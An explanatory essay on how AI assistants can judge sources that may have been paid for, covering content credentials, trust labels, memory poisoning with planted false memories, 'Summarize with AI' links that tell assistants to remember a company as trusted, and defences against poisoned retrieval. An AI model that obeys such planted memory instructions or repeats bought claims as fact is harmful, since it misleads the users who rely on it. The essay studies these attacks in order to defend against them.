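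These shares are invented, and the true ones would depend on the model and the subject. If nobody else has written about the subject, the company's own page might work as well as the newspaper's article, and the newspaper's name would add almost nothing. The name helps most when other pages compete and the assistant favours established sources.

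## What can provenance records prove when the signer has been bought?

An assistant that favours established sources needs to check that a text came from the source named on it. A developer might store the result as a single label, "trusted", which merges four questions: who published the text, whether anyone has altered it, who wrote or paid for it, and whether it is true.

Suppose the regional newspaper publishes the filter manufacturer's paid article about lead without a sponsorship label and digitally signs the page. The table shows what a reader's software could determine about that page.

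| Question | Domain name | Digital signature | Content credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | The newspaper's website | The holder of the newspaper's key | The publishing software, and the newspaper if it adds its identity |
| Has anyone altered it? | Not on its way to the reader, if the connection is encrypted | Not since signing | Not since signing, except in parts the signer left unprotected |
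| Who wrote or paid for it? | No answer | No answer | Only what the signer chose to record |
| Is the claim true? | No answer | No answer | No answer |

### What a content credential contains

To sign the page, the newspaper's software calculates a hash, a short code that depends on every character of the text, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone later changes "all lead" to "some lead", the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

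A content credential is a signed history attached to a file. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. C2PA (2025) describes three parts: assertions, which are statements such as "created" or "edited"; a claim that connects them to the signer; and a signature. Companies have used credentials mostly for images, audio and video, but credentials also work for text. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* provides three ways to attach one to a web page or text file.

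According to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), a checking tool reports a credential as "Valid" if it is intact, and as "Trusted" if the signer is also on C2PA's trust list. Since 2024 that list has covered certificates for hardware and software, so on the filter page "Trusted" would mean only that recognised publishing software signed the file, not that the newspaper is trustworthy. A newspaper that wants to sign under its own name needs an extension, which C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* endorses for this purpose.

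The standard assertions listed in C2PA (2026) include fonts and depth maps, but none identifies a payer. Publishers may define their own assertions, so the newspaper could record the payment. The manufacturer could also add its own signature using the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, which lets a named party state its relationship to content in a form it cannot later disown. Both steps are voluntary, and the manufacturer benefits more from the deal if it stays secret.

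C2PA's own explainer warns that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, adds that trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites national cybersecurity agencies on the danger that legitimate organisations can sign misleading statements. A signature check also "cannot reveal events that were never recorded" (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026), and these include undisclosed payments.

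A signature on training data also can't show that the labels were correct when they were signed. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, changed 48 labels in a set of about 9,600 traffic recordings from "truck" to "car". The resulting model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme proposes that every stage of preparing a dataset sign its output, which would expose anyone who changed a label afterwards. But Dahme also lists a corrupt labelling contractor as a possible attacker, and that contractor's false labels would carry its own valid signature.

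### Faults in the credentials themselves

Credentials also detect alterations less reliably than their design suggests. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. A checking tool showed the false location without a warning, because the standard lets a signer leave parts of a file unprotected. They also replaced timestamps without detection.

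In another case, a photographer's camera signed an AI-generated image, and Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one of two checking tools still showed the signature as valid, and neither showed the revocation. C2PA made the revocation check optional to protect users' privacy. If the bought newspaper were exposed and lost its certificate, some tools could therefore go on accepting the pages it had signed. Fixing all these faults would still not reveal the payment for the filter article.

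A missing credential is only weak evidence that a file is untrustworthy. Signing is optional, and screenshots and most upload systems strip credentials from files, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). C2PA says in its explainer that nobody should judge a file's trustworthiness purely by whether it has a credential, but in its deployment guidance it recommends treating files without one "cautiously". An AI system following this guidance could rank the signed filter article above an unsigned warning from a local water laboratory. Only 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme by May 14, 2026, so many honest publishers probably don't sign yet.

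### Tracking trust inside an AI system

Credentials describe a text's history before an AI system reads it, while information-flow control tracks what the system does with the text afterwards. It labels each piece of data, and anything made from that data inherits the label. Some labels mark secrecy and others mark integrity, which here means how far the system may rely on the data's source. Under the Biba model, data with a low integrity label must not influence an action that requires a higher one.

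Suppose a developer gives the user's own instructions a label of 3, established newspapers 2 and all other websites 1. When the assistant combines two pieces of data x and y, the result takes the lower label:

L(x and y) = min(L(x), L(y))

The software allows an action that requires a label of R only if the combined label of everything the assistant has read so far is at least R. Suppose a user asks the assistant to research water filters (label 3), and it reads a newspaper article (label 2) and a blog (label 1). The combined label is now 1. If ordering a filter requires a label of 3, the software blocks the order regardless of the model's output.

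Researchers have built systems that work this way. In an example from *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an AI agent reads a page at phony.com, and the agent's label drops to that site's level. If the agent then tries to write somewhere that requires the user's level, the program stops with an error. FIDES, a system described in *SPA* (2026), combines the labels of everything its planning model has processed and blocks tool use that would break the rules.

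The rule would make many assistants useless if applied strictly, because reading one web page lowers the label of everything that follows. For example, a programmer may want an agent to follow an installation guide it found online. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the usual exception, endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. Endorsement is the only step that may raise a label. In this case, the programmer might read the guide and approve it.

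### The bought institution as a failed endorsement

A newspaper's editors endorse a claim outside the software. The claim about lead has a label of 1 on the manufacturer's own website, and the same words get a 2 on the newspaper's website. The developer's rule is reasonable as long as editors check what they print. In the filter deal, the endorsement failed because the newspaper took a payment instead of checking, but every program worked as designed and the software still raised the label.

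The AI company's tracking begins when its crawler fetches the page, after the newspaper has replaced the manufacturer's name with its own. If the tracking had covered every step from the manufacturer onward, the article would have kept the manufacturer's label of 1, because combining a 1 with a 2 gives a 1. The same problem arises when a popular plugin is sold, because the users' approval of the old owner still covers the new owner's updates.

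The method still protects against commands. If a developer never lets retrieved text count as the user's instruction, a hidden instruction in the article to email the user's contacts should fail, even if the attacker paid to publish it under the newspaper's name.

One way to enforce this is to divide the work between two models, one that can use tools but never sees untrusted text and one that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Ordinary program code keeps them apart, which is safer than asking a model to ignore commands. *Language-Based Agent Control* notes that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attack-testing system, consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. *Don't say "Jehova" to an LLM* (2025), from Austria's computer emergency team CERT.at, recommends keeping the controls outside the model and limiting what the model can access. The rules can still contain mistakes, and *SPA* points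 out that a system with a separately written policy for each tool is only as secure as those policies.

Blocking commands does not stop the assistant from repeating the article's claims. An assistant that answers questions from the web has to let web text influence its answers, so it can still tell the user that the filter removes all lead. If the user replies "order one", that instruction has a label of 3, which gives the software no basis for blocking the purchase, even though the user has unknowingly endorsed the paid claim.

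### What happens when an assistant believes false text

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the damage that plain false statements can do in agent memory, the notes that some AI assistants keep between conversations. Karunanidhi works for Quantify Labs, which makes Aegis, the memory software tested, and the results are unflattering to Aegis.

The test used LongMemEval, a set of questions whose answers are in a long chat history. For each of 120 questions, a model wrote three short exchanges that gave a false answer. In one case, the user had 20 Spotify playlists and a planted exchange gave the number as 15. The 360 false memories contained no commands and made up about 1.2% of the stored material. They cut accuracy from 85.0% to 30.0%.

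Aegis screens every memory before storing it. In a separate test, its full screening system caught 83.2% of hidden instructions, though most of those catches came from a filter for leaked passwords and keys. It wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The study's abstract pairs the 83.2% with an error rate of 1.5%, but that rate belongs to a simpler version that caught 62%. The screening stopped none of the 360 false memories. Karunanidhi argues that a better screen would not help, because the words alone don't show whether someone has 15 playlists or 20, so a program would already need the correct answer.

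The other defence was ranking by provenance. Aegis gives each memory a trust value based on the channel it arrived through: 0 for web pages, tool output and other untrusted channels, and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. When a question comes in, the program scores each memory as follows, leaving out some minor terms:

score = (similarity weight × similarity to the question) + (trust weight × trust value)

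An untrusted memory can still outrank a trusted one if it matches the question closely enough. The extra similarity it needs is 0.7 × trust weight ÷ similarity weight. Aegis shipped with a trust weight of 0.15 and a similarity weight of 0.60, so an untrusted memory needed 0.175 more similarity. The false memories reused the wording of the questions and had 0.32 more. Karunanidhi then tried a trust weight of 0.35 and a similarity weight of 0.45, which raised the extra similarity needed to 0.544.

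| Test | Correct without trust ranking | Correct with shipped weights | Correct with raised trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False memories are the only untrusted material | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories, plus harmless untrusted material | 31.7% | Not tested | 70.0% |
| No attack, but the true answers arrive untrusted | 85.8% | Not tested | 4.2% |

The shipped weights made no significant difference. The raised weight helped against the attack, and the 70.0% result shows that it still helped when most untrusted material was harmless. But that result overstates the defence's value, because the harmless material never contained an answer and removing it also removed distractions. The program found none of the true answers that arrived through an untrusted channel. The assistant mostly said that it didn't know, which is at least better than giving a false answer.

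The raised weight did not exclude all untrusted material, though Karunanidhi describes it as a filter that does. In the main test, false memories still made up 8.8% of what the assistant read, or about 1.3 of the 15 memories retrieved for each question. The penalty kept out every honest answer from an untrusted channel but let in some lies written to match the question.

Karunanidhi suggests capping the share of retrieved material that may come from untrusted channels, instead of lowering that material's score. Nobody has tested this on Aegis. The cap would have to be below 20% to exclude any of the three false memories, because they filled only 3 of the 15 places in the undefended attack.

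These numbers come from one memory system, one method of measuring similarity, and one model, Claude Sonnet 5, reading the results. The attacker made a single attempt and did not adjust the text to beat the defences, so a determined attacker would probably do more damage.

Since Aegis treats every web page as untrusted, an attacker would gain no ranking advantage from a newspaper's name. A developer who wanted to reward good journalism might instead give established newspapers the 0.7 and leave other sites at 0. With the raised weight, ranking by provenance would help the manufacturer, because an honest page on a small site would need a similarity score more than 0.544 higher than the paid article's to rank above it.

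The study also assumes that attackers cannot change a label. Karunanidhi cites an argument by Yedidel Louck that they often can, by getting an agent to summarise untrusted text in its own words, having a trusted tool repeat it, or manufacturing agreement between sources. Louck's remedy starts by permanently setting each item's origin when the system stores it, which would stop an agent's summary from gaining unwarranted trust. But the system would accurately record the filter article's origin as the newspaper, and that record would not reveal the sale.

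### Writing to the trust record directly

Some companies try to get onto an assistant's list of trusted sources without involving a newspaper. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that they had examined 60 days of links to AI assistants in email traffic and found over 50 different prompts for this purpose, from 31 companies in 14 industries.

Many websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the reader's assistant with a request already filled in. Some of these requests contained an extra instruction. One was to summarise a health company's article and remember the company as a "source of expertise for future reference". Others included a claim that a financial blog was the best source on cryptocurrency, or a sales pitch for the assistant to remember. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company in later conversations, when the user no longer remembers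 the button.

Microsoft found that all the prompts came from real businesses, including a security company, and none from hackers or scammers. Free tools generate the buttons, and their makers advertise the tools as a way to "build presence in AI memory". The reported number covers only links sent by email, so it doesn't measure how common the practice is on the web. Microsoft gives no success rate, but notes that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier attacks on its own assistant, Copilot.

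The link places the company's words in the box where the user normally types, so a simple tracking system would give them the user's label, the highest of those described above. A safer system would label that text as coming from the website that supplied the link and ask the user before saving anything about which sources to trust.

A remembered endorsement can also cover more than the company intended. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a site may also trust anything visitors post there. An outside attacker could then benefit from the endorsement the company planted by posting on its site.

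### What a useful record would hold

If an AI system kept a provenance record with several fields alongside every passage it retrieved, it could use the record to distinguish a newspaper's reporting from the advertisements the paper sells. A single "trusted" label is too coarse for that.

| Field | What an AI company can obtain today | What depends on the intermediary's honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Host | The domain, confirmed by the website's certificate | Very little |
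| Author | A byline, or a signature under a person's or organisation's name | Whether the person named wrote the text |
| Payer | A sponsorship label or a custom assertion, if the publisher adds one | Almost everything |
| Change of ownership | Public traces, such as sale announcements or a new author's name in a plugin's files | Whether the parties disclose a private sale |
| Original of a copy | Earlier pages with matching text, or a source listed in a content credential | Whether the publisher lists its source, though comparing texts can find many copies anyway |

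The host field in a provenance record is the easiest to fill and the least useful against a paid deal, while the author field is harder to fill. A publisher can use the Content Authenticity Initiative's *CAWG identity assertions* to sign under its own name. But a signature shows only that someone accepted responsibility for a text, so the scientists named on the glyphosate review could easily have signed it whether or not they wrote it.

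A copy's content credential can list the earlier files used to make it, which C2PA calls ingredients. A website that republished the filter article could name the newspaper's version as its parent, which would show an AI system that the two pages were not independent reports. The credential usually doesn't include the earlier file itself, so the system has to rely on the republisher's record of having checked it. An AI company with its own archive of the web can also look for matching text without the publisher's cooperation. That would show which page the crawler found first, which isn't always the one published first.

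The hash in a credential normally covers the whole page, so once a retrieval system cuts the page into chunks, a chunk can't be verified by itself. The AI company would have to check the page before cutting it and then copy the results to every chunk. Copying the payer field too would keep an honest publisher's sponsorship notice from getting lost when the page is cut.

Dishonest and careless publishers would both leave the payer field blank. An AI company could ask publishers to sign a statement for each article, either naming the payer or declaring that nobody outside the newsroom paid for it. The newspaper could still lie about the filter article, but it would have signed a false declaration, so a reporter or regulator who later found the manufacturer's payment would not have to argue about whether the newspaper had just forgotten a label. Someone would still have to find the payment,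 because C2PA's tools check the file and its signature, not the newspaper's accounts.

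## How should an AI system weigh a source that may have been bought?

A signed declaration from the newspaper might help an investigator later, but an assistant asked about the water filter has to answer now, without knowing whether anyone paid for the article. It can still estimate how likely a payment is, and give the article less weight the more likely it is.

Let t be the probability that an honest newspaper reports the claim if it is true, and f the probability that it reports the claim if it is false. An honest newspaper's likelihood ratio is then t/f. Let c be the probability that somebody has bought the newspaper's coverage of this claim, and assume that a bought newspaper always prints it, true or not. If the claim is true, the report appears with probability (1 − c)t + c, where the first part comes from honest newspapers and the second from bought ones. If the claim is false, f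 replaces t. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore:

[(1 − c)t + c] / [(1 − c)f + c]

Suppose t is 0.8, f is 0.02, and the assistant gives the claim a 10% chance of being true before reading the article. The table covers 1,000 such claims, of which 100 are true.

| Chance that someone bought the coverage (c) | True claims reported | False claims reported | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a reported claim is true |
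|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 18 | 40 | 82% |
| 0.05 | 81 | 62 | 11.7 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 84 | 194 | 3.9 | 30% |

A one-in-twenty chance of a deal does this much damage because honest newspapers print few false claims. They print 18 of the 900 false claims, and the deals add about 44 more.

The ratio also can't exceed 1/c, because its numerator is at most 1 and its denominator is at least c. When c is 0.05, the ratio is at most 20. Even if the newspaper's honest reporters caught every true claim and no false ones, the article could raise the probability of the filter claim only from 10% to 69%, because the article might have bypassed those reporters.

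The formula uses the same chance of a purchase for true and false claims, though a manufacturer with a true claim might get coverage without paying. The result depends mostly on how often somebody pays to publish a falsehood. If the chance of a purchase is 5% for false claims and zero for true ones, the result only falls from 57% to 56%.

### Dull facts and profitable ones

The value of c is specific to each claim and newspaper, and it rises with what the claim is worth to a buyer. Hardly anyone would pay $90,000 for a secret deal to change the reported date of a council meeting. Suppose c is 0.001 for the meeting date and 0.2 for the claim about the filter, and each claim starts with a 10% chance of being true. The newspaper's report raises that chance to 81% for the meeting date but only to 30% for the filter, so a single trust score for the newspaper would be wrong for at least one of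 them.

Kawada and Kellis (2026) generalize this argument in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. They show that a rational reader should consider both how reliable a source is and how likely it is to make this particular mistake. A single trust score is enough only if the source is equally likely to give each possible wrong answer.

Suppose a magazine picks the best of 11 filters and is right 80% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it names each wrong filter 2% of the time, and the likelihood ratio for its pick is 40. Now suppose half its mistakes favour one advertiser. It wrongly names that advertiser's filter 10% of the time, so the ratio for that filter drops to 8. When the magazine picks any other filter, the ratio rises to about 72 against most of the alternatives, because fewer of its mistakes go there. The magazine is still right 80% of the time, but a reader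 who knows about the advertiser should give much less weight to a pick of the advertiser's filter and more weight to a pick of any other.

An AI company is well placed to estimate what a claim is worth to a buyer. It knows how many people ask about water filters and how often its assistant repeats what it retrieves, while a filter manufacturer has to guess both. It could also compare a publisher's error rate on claims that someone profits from with its error rate on other claims, or try to buy test articles, as Tang and colleagues did in China. These methods would give only a rough estimate of c, but that is better than implicitly setting c to zero, as an assistant does when it accepts a famous newspaper's claims without question.

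Putting the estimate in a prompt may not be enough. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on 12 models. On arithmetic problems, the models gave their own initial beliefs between 20% and 65% of the weight that a rational reader would, so outside evidence changed them too easily. On one type of logic problem, models adopted a suggested answer 93% to 100% of the time after correctly rejecting it in a separate check. A model could likewise recognise that an article looks paid for and still repeat it. Ordinary code that applies the discount before the model writes its answer would avoid that problem.

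### Three newspapers and one payer

Suppose two more newspapers report the filter claim, each with the same t and f and a 5% chance of having sold its coverage. If the three possible deals are unrelated, the assistant can multiply the three likelihood ratios. The product is about 1,600, which raises the claim's chance of being true to 99%.

The calculation changes if one manufacturer either buys all three newspapers or buys none. The likelihood ratio is then:

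[(1 − c)t³ + c] / [(1 − c)f³ + c]

With c at 0.05 this comes to about 10.7, and the claim has a 54% chance of being true, slightly worse than the 57% from one newspaper. Three honest newspapers would all report a true claim only 51% of the time, while three bought ones always report the claim, so their agreement raises the chance that the manufacturer bought the coverage from 5% to 51%. If 20 newspapers all reported the claim, its chance of being true would fall to 12%. Real editors follow each other's stories, so unanimity is less suspicious than this calculation implies.

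A source that the manufacturer can't buy helps far more than extra newspapers. If a public water laboratory with the same t and f, but no chance of a deal, confirmed the first newspaper's report, the claim's chance of being true would rise from 57% to 98%. An assistant with time for one more search should look for a source with a different owner and different income, or one that would lose money if the claim were true.

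Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice who can't judge a subject can choose between two experts who disagree about it. He compared the novice to a juror who did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. In another of his examples, a man in a parked car with his eyes shut hears somebody describing the passing traffic. He has reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. Discovering that a manufacturer paid for a newspaper article also takes away a reason to believe it, because the article does not depend on what the newspaper found out.

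Goldman also warned against simply counting experts. As *Testimonial Norms* summarises his argument, their judgements may be highly correlated because they share information, so agreement doesn't always add evidence. In a paper for Philosophical Studies, the philosopher Zach Barnett proposes a test for when it does. If a reader could have predicted with certainty that twenty people would agree, their shared belief counts as no more evidence than one person's.

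In *When experts disagree*, Coady accepts that counting heads is often a bad idea but argues that Goldman's principle about non-independent opinions isn't true in general. A plausible exception is a newspaper that reprints a rival's story only after calling the laboratory. It depends on the rival for the story, but its decision to print is still some evidence for it. An assistant should therefore ask how likely each newspaper was to print the claim if the claim was false, given that the others had printed it. A reprint made without checking, or a second article from the same payer, would be almost certain to appear even then.

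### Finding the copies

Copying is one kind of dependence between sources, and database researchers worked out how to detect it from the data alone. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives an example with five websites that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sites copied from a third that had several errors. A majority vote gave the wrong employer for three of the five researchers. Discounting the copies corrected two of these, and giving more weight to the more accurate sites corrected the last.

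Their method detects copying by looking for shared mistakes. Two independent sites will often agree on the truth, because there is only one true answer, but they will rarely pick the same wrong answer out of many. Suppose independent sites get 20% of entries wrong, each entry has 100 possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its entries from another site. Under their formula, a shared true entry multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, a shared false entry multiplies them by about 400, and a disagreement divides them by 5. A site that copied from one other site then counts as 0.2 of a vote.

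The false entries are not known at first, so the program alternates between estimating which sites copy and which answers are true, using each estimate to improve the other. Dong and colleagues also note that a copier may add its own data or check some of what it copies, so a program should not ignore copiers entirely.

A manufacturer that buys one article in each of three newspapers would probably escape detection by this method. The newspapers share one false claim, which multiplies the odds of copying by 400, but four disagreements on other subjects divide those odds by 625. The newspapers are independent on everything except the filter. To catch the deal, a program would need to track dependence separately for each subject or advertiser, with much less data for each.

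Text comparison can also miss copies that a language model has rewritten. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. Most copies came from news agencies, shared owners or syndication. Their program linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the 600 versions that three language models had rewritten.

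Copying matters because some models count each reprint as a confirmation. Metales and colleagues gave four older models false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three came from one wire story made little difference to phi4's acceptance rate, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 76% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report, so removing copies could hardly lower its rate.

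Metales and colleagues then tried removing the copies before the model read anything. To catch rewrites, they added a check for whether a later article mentions people, places or organisations missing from an earlier one. In tests on real news articles with inserted claims, phi4 had accepted 57% to 67% of the false claims. Showing it only one article from each group of copies reduced this to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewrites and 34% for rewrites with invented details. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. But the added check recognised only 17% of the articles that human journalists had derived from a common source. They also describe colluding outlets that don't copy each other as an open problem.

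Even with better text comparison, a system that sees only the reports can't always tell repetition from independent confirmation, because either can produce identical reports. Bara (2026) proved this in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, named after the Sybil attack, in which one person pretends to be many. In one of his experiments, AI agents wrote up to 32 reports from the same evidence, and a program that treated the reports as independent estimated a range for the true value. The range contained that value 94% of the time with one report but only 26% of the time with 32.

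Bara also tested whether a program that groups similar reports could identify their origins. Changing how similar the reports looked shifted the program's count of groups by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the true number of origins shifted it by only 0.04. To tell whether three articles share a payer, an assistant therefore needs information from outside the articles, such as a payer field in their provenance records.

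### Limiting the influence of each page

Another approach limits how much any small number of pages can change the answer, without trying to identify the bought page. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, the first such system with a proof. (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, or answering from retrieved documents.) RobustRAG divides the retrieved pages into separate groups and has the model answer from each group alone. In one version, a program then counts the keywords in these answers, discards the rare ones and asks the model to write a final answer from the rest.

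This permits a guarantee. If the honest pages give one answer to a multiple-choice question a lead of four votes, an attacker who controls one page can't change the winner, whatever they write on it. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct under any attack within the set limit. Most of their tests used one malicious page in ten.

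*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps whole pages instead of keywords. It has the model answer from each page separately, then keeps the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. In a test with GPT-4o-mini and ten pages, an attacker who controlled the top result and used hidden instructions cut an undefended system's accuracy from 77% to 49%. The same attack cut ReliabilityRAG's accuracy only from 76% to 70%.

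The two teams disagree about search rankings. Xiang and colleagues refuse to rely on them because an attacker can manipulate them. Shen and colleagues use them because search engines have spent more than twenty years defending them, which makes a high position harder to obtain. A paid article in a respected newspaper supports the more cautious view, because the manufacturer also gets a high ranking.

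*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that converts pages into numerical vectors representing their meaning. The method compares many small combinations of pages and builds its result from one that lies close to most of the others. With 20% of the retrieved texts poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly on one test set and gave the attacker's answer 1% of the time.

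The table shows what each guarantee covers and what happens to it if a manufacturer buys three of the ten pages an assistant retrieves.

| System | What the proof guarantees | What it requires | With three bought pages in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A minimum answer quality for some questions | Honest pages with useful information outnumber malicious ones | Exceeds the one page that most tests allowed |
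| ReliabilityRAG | A high chance of excluding every malicious page, if there are enough pages | At most a fifth of pages are malicious, and the program can usually detect when they contradict honest ones | Exceeds the limit of two |
| PRA-RAG | A limit on how far the combined meaning can shift | Most combinations contain no malicious page | Exceeds the limit of two, if it combines pages in pairs |

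All three proofs hold even if one attacker coordinates the malicious pages, but only if there are few of them. Tan and colleagues argue that poisoning a large share of the pages would be prohibitively expensive. That is doubtful for subjects with few competing pages, given that the seller in China charged $14 for 13 posts.

A common payer also makes it much more likely that many publishers have sold their coverage at once. Suppose each of ten publishers has a 5% chance of having done so. If the deals are unrelated, the chance that at least five have sold is about 1 in 16,000. If one payer buys either all ten or none, it is 1 in 20. A developer who measured how often single publishers sell their coverage and assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of almost 800.

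Tang and colleagues found a case that may exceed these limits. When they asked Baidu's assistant to rank road-bike brands, 51 of the 98 references behind its answers had the promoted brand or its invented hierarchy in their titles. The phrase appeared in the titles of 254 articles from 107 accounts on Bilibili alone. Some of the 51 references may be honest coverage of the brand, but if most of them were paid for, a method that trusts the majority would have little chance of correcting the answer.

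Most pages about lead in tap water don't mention the manufacturer's filter, so they don't contradict the article. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG prompt the model to answer "I don't know" when a page has nothing relevant, and then ignore that page. If seven of ten pages don't mention the filter and the manufacturer bought the other three, only the bought pages count. The proofs therefore offer much better protection for a well-covered question, such as the name of the highest mountain, than for a question about a new product.

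### How companies rate sources now

Google's site-reputation policy, its rule against borrowed rankings, comes close to giving each part of a website its own value of c, because a coupon section can rank poorly while the news pages beside it rank well. Google's concession to European regulators removed the penalties in Europe but left Google free to rank a sponsored section separately. Separate ranking is the part of the policy that matters most to an assistant, which doesn't need to penalize a newspaper for selling coupons as long as the coupon pages don't benefit from the newsroom's reputation.

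A paid article that runs among the ordinary news stories still gets the newsroom's ranking and the newsroom's low value of c.

NewsGuard gives each news site a score from 0 to 100, and Microsoft licensed its ratings for Bing, including the Bing chatbot. Its nine criteria include whether a site labels its advertising and whether it discloses its ownership and financing. Labelling has been worth 7.5 points, so a site that failed only that test would still score 92.5. Such ratings can help an assistant avoid propaganda sites, but they are little help in judging whether a good newspaper was paid to run a particular article. A high score also makes the newspaper's name more valuable to a buyer if assistants rely on the score.

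AI companies also publish guidelines for how their models should treat sources. Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should treat instructions in documents and search results as information, not commands. It should also use judgement about what it reads, for example by trusting a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but being sceptical of unreliable websites. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, quoted text, attached files and tool outputs have no authority to issue instructions by default.

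These rules are much clearer about obeying a source than about believing one. That priority makes sense, because a hidden command can do immediate damage, and a developer can state a nearly absolute rule against obeying it but can't do the same for belief. But general advice to distrust unreliable websites doesn't cover a usually reliable newspaper that has a reason to slant its coverage of one product.

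### The cost of too much distrust

A developer could protect users from paid articles by assuming a high value of c for everything, but users would lose a lot of true information. Suppose the assistant repeats only claims that are more likely true than false, and assumes that c is 0.2 for a newspaper that never sells its coverage. Out of 1,000 claims, the newspaper reports 80 true ones and 18 false ones. The assistant assigns each reported claim a 30% chance of being true, so it rejects all 98. The policy would work much better if c really were 0.2, because the assistant would then reject 84 true claims and 194 false ones.

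The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If repeating a false claim does harm L and withholding a true one does harm M, the assistant should repeat a claim when its chance of being true exceeds L/(L + M). When the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%, and a report with a 57% chance of being true passes. In the filter example, a family that drinks contaminated water suffers far more than one that misses a good product. If repeating the false claim is nine times as harmful, the threshold is 90%, and even an honest newspaper's report, at 82%, isn't enough without further evidence.

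Instructions to distrust repetition can also go wrong. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports from two sources, each report 65% reliable, and told them how closely the reports from the same source depended on each other. This let the researchers calculate the exact probability that a perfect reasoner would give. In some cases they also told the models to count only the earliest report from each source.

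Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction almost perfectly. When reports from the same source made independent errors, following it turned nearly exact answers into ones with a root-mean-square error of about 21 percentage points. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 also did worse in that case, but it improved when the reports were complete copies. Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from one source are worth three separate reports if their errors are independent, about 1.7 or 1.3 at two intermediate levels of dependence, and one if they are copies. The best models could use the level of dependence when they had it, but an assistant reading the web usually has to guess how dependent its sources are.

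According to *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026), Cochrane, which publishes reviews of medical research, tells reviewers in its handbook to link all the reports of one study while keeping the useful information from each. An assistant could do the same with three articles based on one press release, counting the release once but still using what one reporter learned by calling the laboratory.

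Attackers can also exploit an assistant's distrust. If an assistant marks down any product whose praise looks paid for, a rival could buy crude praise for a good filter to discredit it. Karunanidhi warns that if the assistant excludes all untrusted material, attackers can use that exclusion to deny users information that arrives only through untrusted channels. The false rejections that Chen and colleagues measured also help attackers, because a user who can't find out about the honest product may choose a fake one.

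In the long run, the most important effect of discounting sources may be on honest publishers. If assistants discounted every newspaper equally, honesty would bring in less money, and smaller bribes would become worth taking. An AI company that wants newspapers to stay honest has to give more weight to those with a good record, at least on claims where the company can check that record.

An assistant can also repeat the filter claim without endorsing it, by saying that one newspaper reports the claim and that it found no independent test. This works only if the assistant recognises how little evidence it has. When Metales and colleagues let phi4 answer "unsure", it did so for 68% of the false claims after one report, but for only 4% after three copies of that report. When told that the copies came from one source, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unsure" every time.
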